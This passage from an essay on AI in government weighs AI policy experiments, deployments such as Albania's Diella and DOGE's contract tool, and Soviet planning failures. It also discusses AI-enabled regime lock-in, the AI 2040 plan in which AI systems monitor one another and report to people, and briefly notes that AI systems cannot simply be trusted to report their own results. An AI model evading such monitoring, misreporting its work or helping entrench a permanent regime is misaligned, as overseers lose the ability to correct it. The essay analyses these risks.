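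Mowshowitz draws the bleakest conclusion, that the only way out is not to build superintelligence. In *AI #197* (2026) he writes that very strong forces will push towards a handover, and that rejecting it is not itself a plan. But his claim is about systems far more capable than any person, so it doesn't show that a country would lose control of one that calculates housing benefit. He sees nothing strange in delegating some decisions, and mentions that his coding assistant is making some as he writes. Nobody has found a stable arrangement, but that doesn't prove that none exists. His remedy would also have to withstand the same competition, since every country and company would have to keep refusing to build superintelligence as it became cheaper to build.

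### How AI could make a regime permanent

If machine administration became machine rule, people might never be able to reverse it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out the reasons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Past regimes have ended because rulers died and their successors wanted something else, because officials and soldiers stopped obeying, or because a stronger enemy defeated them. AI could remove each of these causes.

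Software doesn't age, and a regime could store exact copies of its goals in many places. If each of ten copies had a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in a hundred billion billion. Any intact copy could be used to restore the others. Written constitutions change because later judges read the words differently, but a regime could preserve the AI system that first interpreted its constitution and consult it in disputes. AI officials and soldiers that shared the regime's goals would have no reason to rebel. If the regime also had enough of the world's economic and military power, it would face no serious outside enemy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such a regime could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

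They argue that this would be feasible, which doesn't make it likely. It requires AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it, and nobody can yet guarantee that. Progress on alignment would therefore make both a benevolent ruler and a permanent tyranny more achievable. The same methods could also protect a good constitution. For example, AI guards that refused to help anyone cancel an election would make it harder to abolish people's power to dismiss their government.

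### AI 2040: delay first, then transfer

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed plan for moving from human control to a limited handover, and it uses AI guards of roughly this kind. A group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

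The two governments first track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. Safety doesn't yet depend on these systems being trustworthy, because they work inside guarded data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. During the pause, the expert-level systems do the research needed to make their successors trustworthy.

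Alexander thinks the delay can't last for ever. Agreements break down. Russia, for example, suspended the nuclear arms treaty New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A cheating government could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods also improve, and eventually a university laboratory could do what now takes a data centre the size of a city. People would have perhaps ten or twenty years to change course.

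In Alexander's scenario, people hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned. The AI systems gain the final say over nuclear weapons, for example, and would refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Presidents and parliaments keep the "policy layer", which would include housing benefit. This reverses machine administration, since people would do the daily governing and machines would have the final say over the use of force. Superintelligence need not follow at once, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

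Transferring so little is a serious answer to the fear of lock-in. Nuclear war is a catastrophic error that no election can reverse, and a system that can only refuse certain orders can't impose its own housing policy. But a parliament might lawfully vote to take the missiles back. The transfer is permanent if the AI may refuse, but if it must obey, a would-be dictator who controls parliament can take them too. One compromise would be to make the AI obey only after two votes with a general election between them, as Sweden requires for changes to its constitution. That would stop a sudden coup and still let parliament recover the missiles, as long as the AI kept to the rule. People would have to judge whether the AI was aligned, as they must before any other handover, but they could base that judgement on years of supervised work.

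The plan's politics are less convincing. The scenario is designed so that the American government makes only good decisions. One reader replied on the project's blog that the scenario assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies. As AI replaces office workers, voters in the scenario secure a dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. Carvalho argues that the people who owned the machines would by then have little reason to pay it. Alexander answers that trustworthy AI forecasters would show voters and politicians which policies work. That might help people who want to share the money but don't know how, but it gives the owners no new reason to share it.

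## How well AI has done at making and running policy so far

Using AI to govern is worth supervising only if AI makes better public decisions than officials do, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Researchers have let AI set taxes, distribute money and draft joint statements in experiments with small groups. A few governments have announced much more ambitious uses.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

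In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy and let an AI planner set its income tax. Four workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them, and earned coins by building houses. Each game lasted ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner chose a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The planner had data on the workers' earnings but not on their skills.

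The workers and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and repeating the ones that scored well. A worker scored higher by ending up with more coins and doing less labour. The planner's score was productivity (all the income earned) multiplied by equality, which is 1 when every worker has the same amount and falls towards 0 as one worker's share grows.

Compared with an economy without taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and cut productivity by 11 per cent, so the score rose by roughly 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). The score was also 16 per cent higher than under a tax set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. Some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years, but the planner's taxes still scored higher.

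In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported a gain of 12 per cent over Saez's formula in a four-worker economy. They also tried the method on a much simpler economy, in which each worker decides only once how much to work. The planner set nearly the same rates there as the formula, which is known to be right for that case. The planner's advantage in the longer game came from features the formula leaves out, such as trade between workers.

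The 2020 experiment also tested the taxes on people. Groups of four Americans, recruited online, played 125 five-minute games for money. The AI's taxes scored about the same as Saez's, and did better than every alternative on another measure that gives more weight to poorer players. These games didn't really test the 16 per cent gain, because people played without trade and under one fixed set of rates, whereas the planner in the simulation could revise its rates every year. People also produced less than the simulated workers. They were slower, and some blocked others from reaching the wood and stone or trapped them in corners.

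Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which used the same method to study pandemic policy, contains a similar warning.

### Letting the players vote

The researchers chose the AI Economist's goal themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for.

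In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds, and one player usually gets more than the others. Each decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it among them. Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, and three poor players each put in both of their two. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three familiar rules would divide it as follows:

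| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Your own contribution plus 60 per cent | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of your coins you gave | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player who gives nothing still gets a quarter of the fund, and contributions fell over time. Returning each player's own contribution encourages giving but makes the rich player even richer. Paying players according to the fraction of their money they give helps the poor players, but the rich player gets back half of what she put in and has little reason to keep giving.

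The AI system developed its rule by practising on simulated players that imitated real ones. The rule paid people mainly by the fraction they gave, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and one of the familiar rules, then voted on which to use in a final round for extra money. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against returning people's own contributions, and 54.5 per cent against paying by the fraction given. In the most unequal games, though, it had no reliable lead over paying by the fraction given.

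Koster and colleagues also trained a second system on simulated players who were perfectly rational, and it won only 43 per cent of the votes against the first. When players started out unequal, the second system gave most of the fund to the three poor players, who have a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the poor players. Both systems were equally good at optimising, but the first had a better model of how people behave. A real government would need such a model for every policy it adopted.

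The AI's rule was also more popular than the choices of former players who had trained for about an hour to divide the fund in ways that would win votes. Those players were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence about how AI would compare with a finance ministry.

### Drafting a common position

DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people who disagree write a joint statement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. The group criticised the draft with the highest predicted result in a vote, and the system then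 revised it.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. However, the mediators were not professionals, and agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a policy, because nobody has to pay for a statement or lose a home because of it.

### What newer experiments changed

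Recent tax experiments use general language models as planners. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set taxes for simulated households and balanced equality and productivity better than Saez's formula did. In *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, language models also played up to 100 workers whose incomes and backgrounds matched American census data. The planner again improved on Saez's formula, and it did better still when the workers voted at intervals. These workers are more varied than the four in the AI Economist, but a language model playing a nurse may not respond to a tax rise as a real nurse would.

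Koster and other colleagues again used human players in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). In this game, the planner hands out money from a fund that will run out if players keep too much of what they receive. The AI learned to be more generous when the fund was full and to temporarily cut off players who gave nothing back. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that behaved similarly and that they could explain, and players liked it better than the original. This suggests that the policy with the best results in a simulation may not be the one a government should adopt, if a slightly different policy is easier to understand.

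### From a game to a country

The AI Economist compared millions of tax policies by running a simulated economy again and again, but a housing ministry can't rerun a year to try a different policy. If it tests its policies in a simulation first, it depends on a model of how tenants and landlords will react, so it faces the knowledge problem again. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the researchers behind these experiments, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that simulated results are only as good as the model and its fit to the data.

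The games also have fixed rules and end quickly. Players can't lobby to change the tax brackets, set up a company abroad or wait for the next planner. A benefit formula that discourages young people from training for a trade might look excellent for five years, so a short game would not reveal the harm. The payoffs are in coins, so the researchers know exactly how well each player has done. There is no such figure for what a man loses when the housing office moves him forty miles from the neighbours who did his shopping.

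A more important difference between Democratic AI and government by machine is that the players could reject the AI's policy. Their votes showed what they wanted and also protected them if the system got this wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can suggest policies that people come to prefer after trying them, but much weaker evidence that an AI would serve people well if they had to accept its policies.

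### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and put it in charge of public contracts. He promised that Diella would make the awarding of contracts "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. An IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself.

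Diella had apparently not awarded any contracts a year after its appointment. Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the use of AI in public procurement should begin that autumn. Even that may be optimistic, because an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of the following year.

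Rama has also described a more modest role for Diella than he first promised. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. Diella would compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers and oversee work such as writing specifications and evaluating bids. The government says people will still make the decisions, which would make Diella a tool or an adviser. In the same speech, Rama said the share of contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent. If so, Albania achieved this with ordinary reforms, before AI had any part in procurement.

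Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. They accuse a criminal group of rigging contracts there and have examined 19 procurement procedures worth up to €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director are among those charged. As of August 2026, prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted anyone. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's own development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

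If the allegations are true, an AI system that worked properly would have prevented only some of this. Prosecutors say the group chose the winners in advance and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. Using AI to compare bids can keep bribes from deciding the winner, but if all but one bidder have been frightened away, the system will still choose the bid that remains. Some of the contracts were also state secrets, so journalists and rival companies had little chance of noticing that anything was wrong.

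Public attention seems to have helped in another case. On 10 September 2026 a state-owned health body awarded a four-year kidney dialysis contract, worth up to $45 million, to the only bidder. The contract had been attracting scrutiny, and by 25 September the authorities had cancelled it because of serious errors in the documents, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (2026).

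### AI in lawmaking, companies and budget cuts

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help to write its laws and suggest regular updates to them. The government expected to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* argues that drafting rarely delays a law, since most of the time goes on negotiating and amending it. If a law took two years, including two months of drafting, cutting the drafting time by 70 per cent would save about six weeks, or 6 per cent of the total. To save much more, the government would have to shorten the negotiation and amendment, when people are most likely to notice mistakes.

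The same essay warns that AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, which would make it easier to hide loopholes for favoured interests. The risk is greater in a country like the Emirates, where voters don't directly elect the legislators. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, also announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the system's effect unless the government publishes both its advice and the ministers' decisions.

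*Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (O'Connell, 2026) discusses Argentina's 2026 proposal to allow companies run by AI. Such a company could show how well AI chooses the means to a clear goal, in this case profit. But its customers could go elsewhere and it could go bankrupt, so its success would be little evidence of how well the same system would run a country whose people could not leave.

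In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used AI to select contracts to cancel. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (ProPublica, 2025) examines one example. An engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care for former soldiers, instructed a language model to mark contracts as "munchable" if they didn't directly support patient care. The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

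The model marked more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and the engineer told ProPublica he would not recommend simply following his code's output. Some of the blame therefore lies with people, who decided how much of each contract the model would read and what counted as patient care.

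In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) write that DOGE saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation. DOGE also planned to use AI to help remove about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Sanders and Schneier blame the aims of the people in charge more than the technology. They would rather have AI do the first review of documents in disability claims, since about 30,000 Americans a year die while waiting for a decision.

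### Which kinds of efficiency the cases tested

Of the three merits that people call efficiency, the experiments mostly tested the choice of means, and the deployments mostly promised faster processing.

| Case | Processing | Choice of means | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist and later tax planners | Not tested | Better than a standard formula in simulations, about level with it in short games with people | Researchers set the goal |
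| Democratic AI | Not tested | More popular than three familiar rules overall | Players' votes set the goal |
| Habermas Machine | Not tested | Wrote statements that people slightly preferred to a mediator's | Helped people to express shared goals but did not choose any |
| Diella | Promised for procurement | Not tested | Ministers set the goal |
| UAE lawmaking | Promised | No public test | Hereditary rulers set the goal |
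| Argentina's AI-run companies | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DOGE contract review | Fast, with serious errors | Not tested separately | Officials set the goal |

Many of these results come from systems much weaker than today's best. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A current model could read a whole contract and would probably make far fewer mistakes than DOGE's model did. It might also design better taxes than any of the planners in these experiments.

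A computer can check a proof, and a programmer can test a program by running it, but a government learns whether a housing policy works only after people have lived under it. AI systems also can't simply be trusted to report on their own results. Older welfare systems that followed fixed rules provide the longest record of software making decisions about people. The longest record of planners with power over a whole economy comes from human governments, above all those of the Soviet Union and China.

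## Soviet planning: rapid industrial growth and famine

The Soviet Union planned its economy from 1928 until the state collapsed in 1991. In that time it turned from a country of peasants into an industrial power, and millions of its people starved. Its record is much better evidence of what happens to information and warnings when one authority sets the targets and nobody can vote it out than of how well an AI could do the planning calculations, because the planners had no useful computers for most of the period.

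### How planners made a plan

Very few people ran the planning system. The Politburo, a committee of about ten Communist Party leaders under Joseph Stalin, chose the priorities, and the state planning committee, Gosplan, turned them into targets for each industry. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* uses party and state archives to show how few staff these bodies had. Gosplan employed only 900 people in the early 1930s, including the national statisticians. In the government's own small planning office, one official and a secretary handled all matters involving cars and aircraft.

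The yearly plan went through three stages, which Linz, in *Material Balances*, describes. Gosplan first sent provisional output targets, called control figures, down through the ministries to the factories. The factories replied with lists of the materials they would need. Gosplan then drew up a material balance for each good, which is a table of where the good will come from and where it will go. With invented figures, the balance for tyres might look like this:

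| Sources | Thousand tyres | Uses | Thousand tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| New production | 900 | Lorry and tractor factories | 700 |
| Stocks | 50 | Replacements for worn tyres | 250 |
| Imports | 50 | Exports | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,000 |

Suppose the Politburo wants more lorries, and these need another 100,000 tyres. If Gosplan raises the tyre factories' target, they need more rubber, which upsets the rubber balance, and correcting that upsets the balance for the chemicals used to make rubber. It was quicker for planners to cut the number of replacement tyres. A market would have raised the price of tyres, but planners usually left it unchanged and let low-priority users, above all consumers, go short.

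Planners working by hand could not follow such a chain of corrections to its end, though a computer could. An annual plan contained balances for fewer than 30,000 of the country's 12 million or so goods, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017). Most of the rest appeared only as part of a larger category, if at all. A plan for men's footwear could therefore balance and still leave the country with too many casual shoes and too few work boots.

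Ministers also bargained over the targets. They wanted low output targets and large investment budgets, and the most important ministers sat on the Politburo, where they could fight for both. This bargaining sometimes corrected a serious mistake. The early plans called for 45 million tons of pig iron in 1937, but the minister for heavy industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, pointed out that his plants had made only 5 million in 1930. In 1931 Gosplan proposed reducing the 1937 target to between 25 and 30 million, and the Politburo cut the 1932 target from 17 million to 9 or 10 million.

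So a government without elections could admit that a target was absurd. But Gosplan had taken a risk. Stalin had purged it a year earlier for supporting moderate plans, and Temin notes in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning* that from late 1930 it chose staff for their politics instead of their technical skill. Gregory thinks Gosplan would not have proposed the cut without Stalin's approval. The objection to the iron target came from one of Stalin's allies, who had supporting reports from engineers and, like Stalin, wanted more iron.

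### Why factory managers hid what they could make

Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect* that a factory manager who met his output target earned a bonus of 40 to 60 per cent of his monthly salary, and more if he beat it. Planners based the next year's target on what he had achieved. Like a ratchet, the target could easily go up but not down.

Suppose a tyre factory can make 110,000 tyres a year, but the planners believe it can make only 100,000 and set that as the target. The manager gets 6,000 roubles for meeting the target and another 200 for every thousand tyres above it. Next year's target will be this year's output plus 3 per cent. An open manager makes all the tyres he can, while a cautious one makes exactly 100,000.

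| Year | Open manager's target | His output | His bonus | Cautious manager's target and output | His bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 113,300 | 110,000 | 0 | 103,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 113,300 | 110,000 | 0 | 106,090 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 113,300 | 110,000 | 0 | 109,273 | 6,000 |

Over four years the cautious manager earns 24,000 roubles and the open manager 8,000, while the country loses about 21,600 tyres. In the fifth year even the cautious manager's target exceeds what his factory can make, so he has a reason to ask for new machinery well before then. He would also order more rubber than he needs. Gosplan would wrongly conclude that rubber was scarce and that the factory was working at full capacity.

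The result depends on the manager expecting to stay. If he knew he would move to another job after a year, he would earn more by making all the tyres he could. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question the conventional view that the ratchet makes managers produce below their maximum. But managers had many ways to hide capacity without leaving machines idle. Linz describes some who produced extra goods, did not report them, and sold them unofficially or swapped them for materials.

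A factory's output is a fair guide to what the factory can do until the manager's bonus depends on it. After that, the figure also reflects what the manager wants the planners to believe. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistics become less reliable when governments use them as targets. A target measures only part of what people want, and those who must meet it neglect the rest. A nail factory does best by making a few heavy nails if its target is set by weight, or many tiny ones if it is set by number.

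Managers who couldn't meet a target sometimes claimed they had. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied the records of courts and party investigators and found that such frauds often involved several people. If a tyre factory reported tyres it had not made, the lorry factory waiting for them would find out at once, so its managers had to agree to keep quiet. The local party officials who supervised both factories also wanted to report success. Anyone who exposed a fraud was likely to suffer for it, because the authorities praised whistle-blowers in principle but did not protect them.

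The best-known fraud began in 1958, when Stalin's successor Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in the province of Riazan, made spectacular promises, and other regions copied him. They slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted future deliveries as present ones, and passed the same meat from province to province so that each could count it. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. The fraud came to light within about two years because people could see for themselves, without relying on anyone's report, that the shops had no more meat than before.

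AI could detect much of this cheating by comparing a factory's claims with its electricity use and deliveries. But factories would still have an incentive to cheat, and they could use AI to do it.

### Growth under the plans

Despite this waste, the Soviet Union industrialised fast. In *1937 - Report on the Census*, Ivan Kraval' (1937), the head of the Soviet statistics office, told Stalin that 51.9 million people lived in towns, up from 26.3 million in 1926.

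Moving people out of farming was a powerful way to raise output. In 1928 farming occupied 87 per cent of workers but produced only 48 per cent of national income, according to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024). The average worker outside farming therefore produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. If productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving a tenth of all workers from farms to factories would have raised national income by about a third. By the late 1930s the economy had recovered from the revolution and civil war and caught up with where it would have been if growth under the tsars had continued.

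Economists disagree about whether the Soviet Union needed a planned economy to industrialise rapidly. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), one of the most favourable accounts, the economic historian Robert Allen credited Soviet policy with moving enough labour and capital into industry to produce rapid growth. He also thought living standards had fared better than earlier scholars believed. Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman had estimated that consumption per head fell during industrialisation and did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen's critics reply that he overestimated how much of the harvest was left for people to eat, and they prefer surveys of what Soviet households consumed.

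Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They divide the economy into farming and everything else, and measure how far the use of labour and capital in each period differed from what a smoothly working market would produce. This lets them estimate how Russia would have grown with the obstacles of a different time or country. They agree with Allen that the great movement of workers and capital drove growth. But productivity fell short of the tsarist trend by about 10 per cent in farming and 7 per cent in manufacturing, which cancelled out the gain. National income ended up close to the tsarist trend, and people had less to live on because the state invested so much. They estimate that Russia would have done substantially better with interwar Japan's policies and productivity.

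Such estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. Before 1928 the Soviet government had allowed markets in farming and small-scale manufacturing under its New Economic Policy. If it had kept that policy and productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, as in Japan, the economy would have far outgrown Stalin's. If productivity had grown at the tsarist rate of 0.5 per cent, Stalin's economy would have been the larger by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have lived worse under Stalin. Another study, which uses the growth of other countries to predict Russia's path without the 1917 revolution, generally finds that Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was.

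Sergei Guriev co-wrote both the less favourable study and the survey that compares it with Allen's, so the survey is not neutral. But both studies find that the economy would probably have done better if the government had continued the New Economic Policy and never forced peasants into collective farms. Forced collectivisation, the deadliest part of Stalin's programme, was therefore probably not necessary for the programme's success.

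The postwar gains are easier to accept. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that income per head grew by 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s and kept pace with American growth until the early 1970s. Soviet citizens also grew taller in the first postwar decades, which suggests that they ate better and were healthier as children.

### The famine of 1932–33

Stalin's government needed grain to feed factory workers and to export. From late 1929 it forced peasants to give up their family farms and join collective ones, which made the grain easier to take. It exiled about two million people as kulaks, the party's name for richer peasants, many of whom had been among the most productive farmers. Other peasants slaughtered or neglected the animals they were about to lose. Between 1929 and 1932 the country lost 42 per cent of its horses, which pulled the ploughs.

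Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, explain how the grain quotas came to exceed what the countryside could spare. The first five-year plan, published in 1928, set quotas meant to leave peasants enough to live on, but it assumed that harvests would grow quickly everywhere. They fell instead. Officials published inflated harvest figures as proof that collective farming worked, so Markevich and colleagues reconstructed the true ones from a secret assessment that Gosplan had written for the highest officials. Their figures for Ukraine, in millions of tons, show how the state's share rose as the harvest shrank:

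| Year | Harvest | Taken by the state | Share taken | Left in the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 15.5 |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 9.5 |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 4.9 |

After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person per day but needed an estimated 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken nothing from them, they would have had just over one kilogram. The rest of the Soviet Union had also grown enough to feed itself without Ukrainian grain.

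News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not reduce its demands for grain. Hungry peasants then ate grain they had kept for seed, which made the next harvest even smaller. According to documents cited in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule* (Merridale, 1996), the secret police reported on the famine and many people pleaded with Moscow for help. Some of these appeals worked. Gregory notes that regional officials persuaded Stalin to lower their quotas and give them more seed.

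But Stalin treated much of the opposition as disloyalty. In August 1932 he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". He cut the original targets but sent Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to collect what remained. In December a secret decree accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party of sabotage and ordered regional authorities to crush resistance. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of both regions to stop peasants from leaving. The aid Ukraine received in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day. In May, at the height of the famine, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

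By 1934 the death rate had returned to normal. The deadly combination of high quotas and closed borders did not last as long as many bad policies in democracies, but it was a catastrophic error that no later reversal could undo. Collective farming itself continued for almost four decades after Stalin's death.

Estimates of the death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million, partly because officials did not register many deaths. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine, and between 1 and 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, which lost a larger share of its population than any other Soviet republic.

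Historians still dispute whether Stalin meant Ukrainians to die, and nobody has found an order from him to starve Ukraine. Some, such as Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum, see the famine as a deliberate attack on Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft think Ukraine suffered so much because it was a farming region with bad weather.

Markevich and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Provinces that grew less grain per person did not have more deaths, as they should have if poor harvests had caused the famine. Among provinces that grew the same amount, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths, and this was also true outside Ukraine. The state also took more of their grain, with an estimated difference of 18 percentage points of the harvest between a wholly Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians. Ukrainian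 areas did not have unusually high mortality in 1892, during the last great famine under the tsars, so the pattern probably wasn't due to a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or society.

One estimate is that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 77 per cent lower in the three republics and 92 per cent lower in Ukraine. These figures are uncertain because no records give deaths by ethnic group, so they had to be inferred from the ethnic make-up of each province, and because the calculation leaves out Kazakhstan. But the same pattern appears in comparisons of the much smaller districts within each province, which makes it hard to dismiss.

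The study does not establish when the leadership decided to let Ukrainians starve. As early as 1928, the planners intended to leave less grain in Ukrainian areas than in others with the same production target, but nobody would have starved if the harvests had been as large as they expected. The leaders may have wanted only to weaken a group that resisted collective farming, and then chosen to take the grain rather than save lives when the harvest failed. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime responsible in either case.

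They also discuss an explanation economists first proposed for China's later famine. Peasants and local officials had good reason to report less grain than they had, as the cautious tyre manager did. A government that knows this can't easily tell a failed harvest from a false report, so it keeps collecting grain until it is sure the harvest failed. It will take longest to believe any group it especially distrusts.

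An AI planner could help with that problem by estimating the harvest from satellite images. In 1932 this might have saved many people if the leaders simply doubted the reports of hunger. If they wanted to punish Ukrainian peasants, better information would have helped them find the remaining grain.

### The suppressed census of 1937

In 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the population had reached 168 million. By 1937 official records of births and deaths implied a total of at least 170 million. But the census of 6 January 1937 counted 162 million.

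The records were wrong because they missed many deaths. In 1933, street cleaners in Kyiv collected 9,472 bodies, but officials registered fewer than half of them. In his report to Stalin and Molotov, Kraval' called the running count "steeply inflated" and defended the census as more thorough than the previous one. He did not mention the famine, and wrote that the regions that had lost people were those where kulaks had most viciously resisted collective farming.

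This tactful explanation did not save him. The government suppressed the results, and Merridale reports that it arrested and executed the officials responsible for the census. In September it declared the census invalid. A Soviet article about the next census, translated on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History as *Duty of the Whole People*, accused "wreckers" of listing servants and governesses, occupations that had supposedly vanished from the country long before.

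The new census in 1939 again found fewer people than the leaders wanted. This time Stalin accepted the result after statisticians had raised it slightly, to about 170 million. The government could still get a roughly accurate count of its people, but it had killed experts for producing one, and any statistician who later had bad news to report would have known that.

Stalin understood that people withheld information from him out of fear. According to Gregory, Stalin complained that his colleagues settled their disagreements before they came to him: "I can't know everything and they want to make me a rubber stamp." He preferred Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, who told him openly when he disagreed. In 1947 Voznesensky persuaded Stalin to raise the investment budget from 40 billion roubles to 50 billion. Voznesensky's rivals later conspired against him, and he was executed for treason.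 Even when a ruler wants honest advice, advisers may withhold it if they fear they will be punished later.

### The long slowdown

After Stalin's death the Soviet Union had no more famines, but growth gradually slowed. Income per head rose by 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s but by only 0.7 per cent a year in the 1980s. Over a decade, the first rate raises income by 40 per cent and the second by only 7 per cent. Finland and Japan caught up with the rich countries while the Soviet Union fell further behind.

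Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after they accounted for investment and education. Japan and South Korea had also kept adding machines, the habit economists often blamed for poor Soviet growth, but Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines. A building site with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh digger unless it can find another driver or reorganise the work, so each additional rouble of investment produced less than the one before.

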